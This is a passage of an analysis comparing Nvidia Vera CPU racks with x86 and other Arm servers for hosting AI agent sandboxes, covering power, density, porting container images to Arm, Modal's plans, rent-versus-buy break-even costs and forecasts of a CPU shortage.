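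Power is a weaker argument for Vera. If memory adds 40 watts to each Vera chip and 100 to 200 watts to each EPYC, Vera uses about 5.6 watts per core and the EPYC uses 3.1 to 3.6. A Vera core would then have to do 1.5 to 1.8 times as much work as an EPYC core to be equally efficient. It probably comes close to that range, but nobody has published a measurement of both racks.

AMD's newer Venice chips would change the comparison if a Twin server could cool the 600-watt, 256-core model. Going by the SPEC scores in the earlier section, 160 of these chips, with 40,960 cores in total, would do about 1.4 times as much work as 256 Veras at a lower combined TDP. This would need a newer server design, because the servers in heise online's count support at most 500 watts per CPU.

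Many sites can't use this density. In a hall that supplies 40 kW per rack, either of these racks would have to be left partly empty, so work per watt and per dollar are more useful comparisons. Density is worth paying for where floor space is scarce and the power and cooling for a full rack already exist.

### Air-cooled Vera servers

Supermicro also sells Vera in air-cooled servers one or two rack units high. They suit an operator that needs hundreds or a few thousand cores, or whose building has no liquid cooling. They use the same chip as the rack, so software that runs on them should run on the rack too.

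Servers with two Veras each need far more floor space than the liquid-cooled rack. If each server draws 1.25 kW, including its fans, an ordinary 15 kW rack can hold 12 of them, with 2,112 cores in total. Matching the liquid-cooled rack would take 11 such racks. An operator that wants a quarter of the liquid-cooled rack's capacity would need only three, and could add servers one at a time as its agents' demand grew.

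Some agents need tools that a CPU can't run well. Daytona, for example, offers sandboxes with GPUs for agents that do 3D rendering or design work. The small server that Supermicro previewed in March suits this work because it has room for six of Nvidia's RTX PRO GPUs.

Other manufacturers sell similar machines, which gives a buyer some bargaining power. *HPE’s Big Nvidia Vera CPU Bet* (Burke, 2026) describes a Vera server that HPE includes in its packaged private cloud for AI. That may suit a business that wants to run agents on its own premises but has no team to assemble the software. heise online also names Dell and Lenovo as sellers and says single-processor versions are planned.

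### Dense x86 servers and other Arm servers

Dense x86 servers are the better choice when an operator has many existing x86 programs, or many agents that can tolerate a slower core. The operator can also mix them with fast x86 servers to suit different jobs, which is easy because the same container image runs on both. Coutand counts this mixing as a drawback and argues that Vera saves providers from having to do it. But adding Vera to an x86 fleet is harder than mixing x86 chips, because it brings in a second instruction set.

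The label "agentic" isn't a reason to pay more for a CPU. Roach (2026), in *Nvidia says it's 'absurd' to assume that company predicted the agentic moment*, reports that AMD has criticized Nvidia, and to a lesser extent Arm, for claiming to have created CPUs specifically for agents. Nvidia replied that it had designed Vera from basic principles and "product intuition", without foreseeing the present demand. So Vera is a fast general-purpose CPU that happens to suit agents, and other fast CPUs may suit them too.

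Several of those are Arm chips. Nvidia recommends its older Grace CPU to teams that can't wait for Vera, although Vera was 1.6 to 1.9 times as fast in outside tests. Amazon and Google design Arm CPUs for their own clouds. Liang (2026) argues in *Nvidia's Vera CPU targets go beyond Intel and AMD* that Nvidia is competing with these companies as much as with Intel and AMD.

Customers generally rent Amazon's and Google's Arm chips by the hour. An operator that has never used Arm can therefore cheaply test whether its software works on it before buying Vera hardware. The test won't predict how fast the software will run on Vera, but most programs that fail on one Arm server will also fail on another.

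### The cost of moving to Arm

Most of the work of moving to Vera is in container images, the packaged files from which a sandbox starts. Images contain compiled programs, so each image needs an Arm version to run on Vera. If all of an image's parts exist for Arm, the operator can rebuild it from the same instructions and publish both versions under one name. Each server then downloads the version it needs.

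Well-maintained software often runs on Arm without trouble. ClickHouse, for instance, ran its standard program on Vera with no special tuning. Problems are more likely with old or obscure dependencies. A Python package may look like pure Python but include a compiled library published only for x86. Someone then has to compile the library for Arm, switch to another version or replace the package.

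Training makes this harder because it may use thousands of images, each with an old version of a project and the exact packages that version needs, and changing a package can change the task. Suppose a developer has 2,000 images and can rebuild 95% of them automatically. If an engineer spends two hours on each of the other 100, the work takes 200 hours, or $30,000 at $150 an hour. That is small compared with the likely cost of a rack, but not with the cost of two or three servers.

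A task that starts can still give a wrong result. Arm and x86 processors may round some calculations differently because their compilers and libraries differ. They also have different rules for the order in which one core's memory writes become visible to other cores, so a program with a hidden timing bug may work on x86 and fail on Arm. In training, such failures would also distort the scores.

Developers can catch many of these errors by running each task's known correct solution on Vera and checking whether it still passes. They could then send the tasks that fail to an x86 machine. Modal's benchmark used a similar check. According to Killian, it consisted of 50 solutions from Terminal-Bench and their verifiers, the programs that check the results.

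Some tasks need x86. An agent may have to test a product its company sells only for x86, or work with a commercial program whose source code it can't get. Dina reports that many business applications run only on Windows, which led Daytona to add Windows sandboxes. Most of those applications target x86. Emulation can cover occasional use, but its slowdown would quickly cancel the speed advantage the buyer paid for.

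Even after the move, an operator with both kinds of server has to build and test each image for both and keep spare capacity of each.

### Modal's mixed fleet

All of Modal's sandboxes now run on x86. EconoTimes' *Modal Plans Nvidia Vera CPUs for AI Sandboxes After Throughput Tests* (2026) reports that Modal will add Vera but keep its Intel and AMD machines, and that its chief executive, Erik Bernhardsson, plans to use the hardware that performs best for each job. Tom's Hardware's *Modal taps Nvidia Vera CPUs after firm's internal tests show 2x throughput* also describes a mixed fleet.

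In the test, Vera's large lead under heavy load became small and inconsistent when tasks ran one at a time on an idle machine, which explains why no single processor is best for every job. Modal's servers are often crowded. According to EconoTimes, each can hold hundreds of containers and virtual machines, and a sandbox's CPU use can rise to ten times its usual level while it installs software. However, the test left out network calls, so it is a poor guide to installations that spend most of their time downloading.

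Modal still has to adapt its infrastructure and the system that builds its customers' images. In mid-October it had received one Vera server, and it has not said when customers will get access. Its annualized revenue had just passed $1 billion, so the slow start is probably due to caution rather than lack of money. Modal also plans to expand its Vera fleet with the help of cloud providers, which suggests it may rent much of the capacity and leave the liquid cooling to them.

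Smaller operators could also test one server and then get their images working on Arm before deciding how many Vera CPUs to buy. They have more reason to do so, because a single rack would be a much larger share of their capacity than of Modal's.

### Renting or owning

Whether an operator should rent sandboxes or buy the rack depends mostly on utilization, the average share of the rack's capacity that the operator would use. An owner pays for idle cores, while a rental customer can stop paying for most of them.

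Modal's *Sandboxes* page lists a price of $0.1419 an hour for a physical core, plus $0.0240 an hour for each GiB of memory. A training sandbox that uses one core and 2 GiB therefore costs about 19 cents an hour. Renting 22,528 of them, one for each core in the rack, would cost $4,278 an hour, or $37.5 million over a full year.

No price for the rack appears to be public, so the comparison has to run backward, from the rent to the highest price worth paying:

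Break-even price = years of use × (utilization × yearly rent at full use − yearly running costs)

The table assumes the rack lasts four years and costs $1 million a year to run, including staff, software, space and repairs. Electricity for 142 kW at 10 cents per kWh would be about $124,000 of that. The last column uses the much lower prices of Northflank, a competitor of Modal, and counts two virtual CPUs (vCPUs) as one core.

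| Utilization | Yearly rent at Modal's price | Break-even rack price against Modal | Break-even rack price against Northflank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $37.5 million | $146 million | $35 million |
| 50% | $18.7 million | $71 million | $16 million |
| 25% | $9.4 million | $33 million | $5.9 million |
| 10% | $3.7 million | $11 million | None |

At 10% utilization, renting from Northflank would cost slightly less than running the rack, even before counting the rack's purchase price. At full utilization, buying is likely to be cheaper than either service, unless the rack costs tens of millions of dollars. Between these extremes, the cheaper option depends on Supermicro's quote and the rent the operator can negotiate.

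The table leaves out differences in core speed. If a Vera core does 1.5 times as much work as the core it replaces, the rack could replace 1.5 times as much rented capacity and would be worth correspondingly more. However, few customers who need this much capacity would pay list price for it. Modal's standard plans allow 250 or 10,000 sandboxes at once, so anyone who wants 22,500 has to negotiate a contract.

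Operators may not reach high utilization. In the system that *VenusRL* describes, the sandboxes used only about 8% of the servers' memory on average. A laboratory may also train for three weeks and then leave its rack idle for a month while it analyzes the results.

Billing rules matter as much as the listed rates. Modal charges for the resources a customer reserved or those the sandbox used, whichever is larger, with a minimum of an eighth of a core. Modal says most competitors charge for the reserved amount. E2B, for example, has charged for every second a sandbox runs, even when it is idle. Northflank published the other providers' prices in May, in a comparison where its own were the lowest. The table below applies these prices to an hour in a sandbox with 2 GiB of memory and one core or two vCPUs.

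| Provider | Core busy for the whole hour | Core busy for 10% of the hour |
|---|---|---|
| Modal | 19.0 cents | 7.8 cents |
| E2B and Daytona | 13.3 cents | 13.3 cents |
| Northflank | 5.0 cents | 5.0 cents |

Modal costs more than E2B for training but less for a live agent that spends most of its time waiting. Memory still makes up more than half of Modal's charge for the live agent, because the sandbox keeps its 2 GiB while the agent is idle. Customers whose agents pause for long periods would do better with a provider that can save the sandbox and stop charging for it.

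Many operators will do best by owning enough for their steady load and renting the rest. Suppose a laboratory needs 20,000 cores around the clock and 100,000 for five hours a week. One rack covers the steady load. Renting the other 80,000 cores at Modal's price, with 2 GiB of memory each, would cost about $4 million a year. Running four more racks to cover the peak would also cost about $4 million a year, not including the purchase price.

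Renting also avoids the months of site preparation. Daytona can start a new sandbox in 60 milliseconds, according to Kahn (2026), in *Daytona, a startup building the ‘agentic cloud,’ valued at $1 billion*. But if the sandboxes are far from the GPUs, every tool call has to cross the network. At 50 milliseconds per round trip, 50 calls add 2.5 seconds to a task, which is a real delay if the task takes ten seconds but hardly matters if it takes ten minutes. Operators that want Vera but don't have a building that can cool it can rent it from Oracle or CoreWeave, an option that particularly suits those already renting GPUs from the same company.

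### Forecasts of a CPU shortage

Ivan Burazin, Daytona's chief executive, told Dina that he expects a CPU shortage "bigger than the GPU crunch". If he is right, buying early would protect an operator from rising rents. In the example above, if rents doubled, a rack bought at a given price would break even at half the utilization.

Burazin has an interest in this forecast. Daytona sells CPU capacity for agents, and Kahn reports that it had just raised $60 million at a $1 billion valuation. Investors can justify that valuation only if demand keeps growing. Fear of a shortage also encourages customers to sign long contracts. But Burazin sees demand that outsiders don't. Daytona's revenue has grown by about 51% a month, and its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia.

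He also gave Kahn a rough estimate that Meta's personal agent, Muse, would need $2.8 billion worth of sandboxes to serve 100 million users, or $28 per user. The estimate depends on his statement that every chat has its own computer, and it could be much lower if Meta suspends idle sandboxes or puts several chats on one machine.

The public evidence about Vera's supply is mixed. In a June article on HPE, Burke reported that customers faced supply constraints and rising memory prices, but also that Nvidia had promised there would be enough Vera chips. Oracle's launch in October suggests that large cloud companies are getting them. Modal had only one server that month, though it may not have wanted more before its software was ready. Supermicro offers the rack "on request" without a delivery time, which could reflect either a shortage or ordinary sales practice for such a large machine.

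Memory may be the bigger risk to the price. The recommended configuration has 200 TB, so each extra dollar per gigabyte adds $200,000 to the cost of a rack. A buyer worried about supply should ask for a quote that fixes both the memory price and the delivery date, with compensation if Supermicro delivers late.
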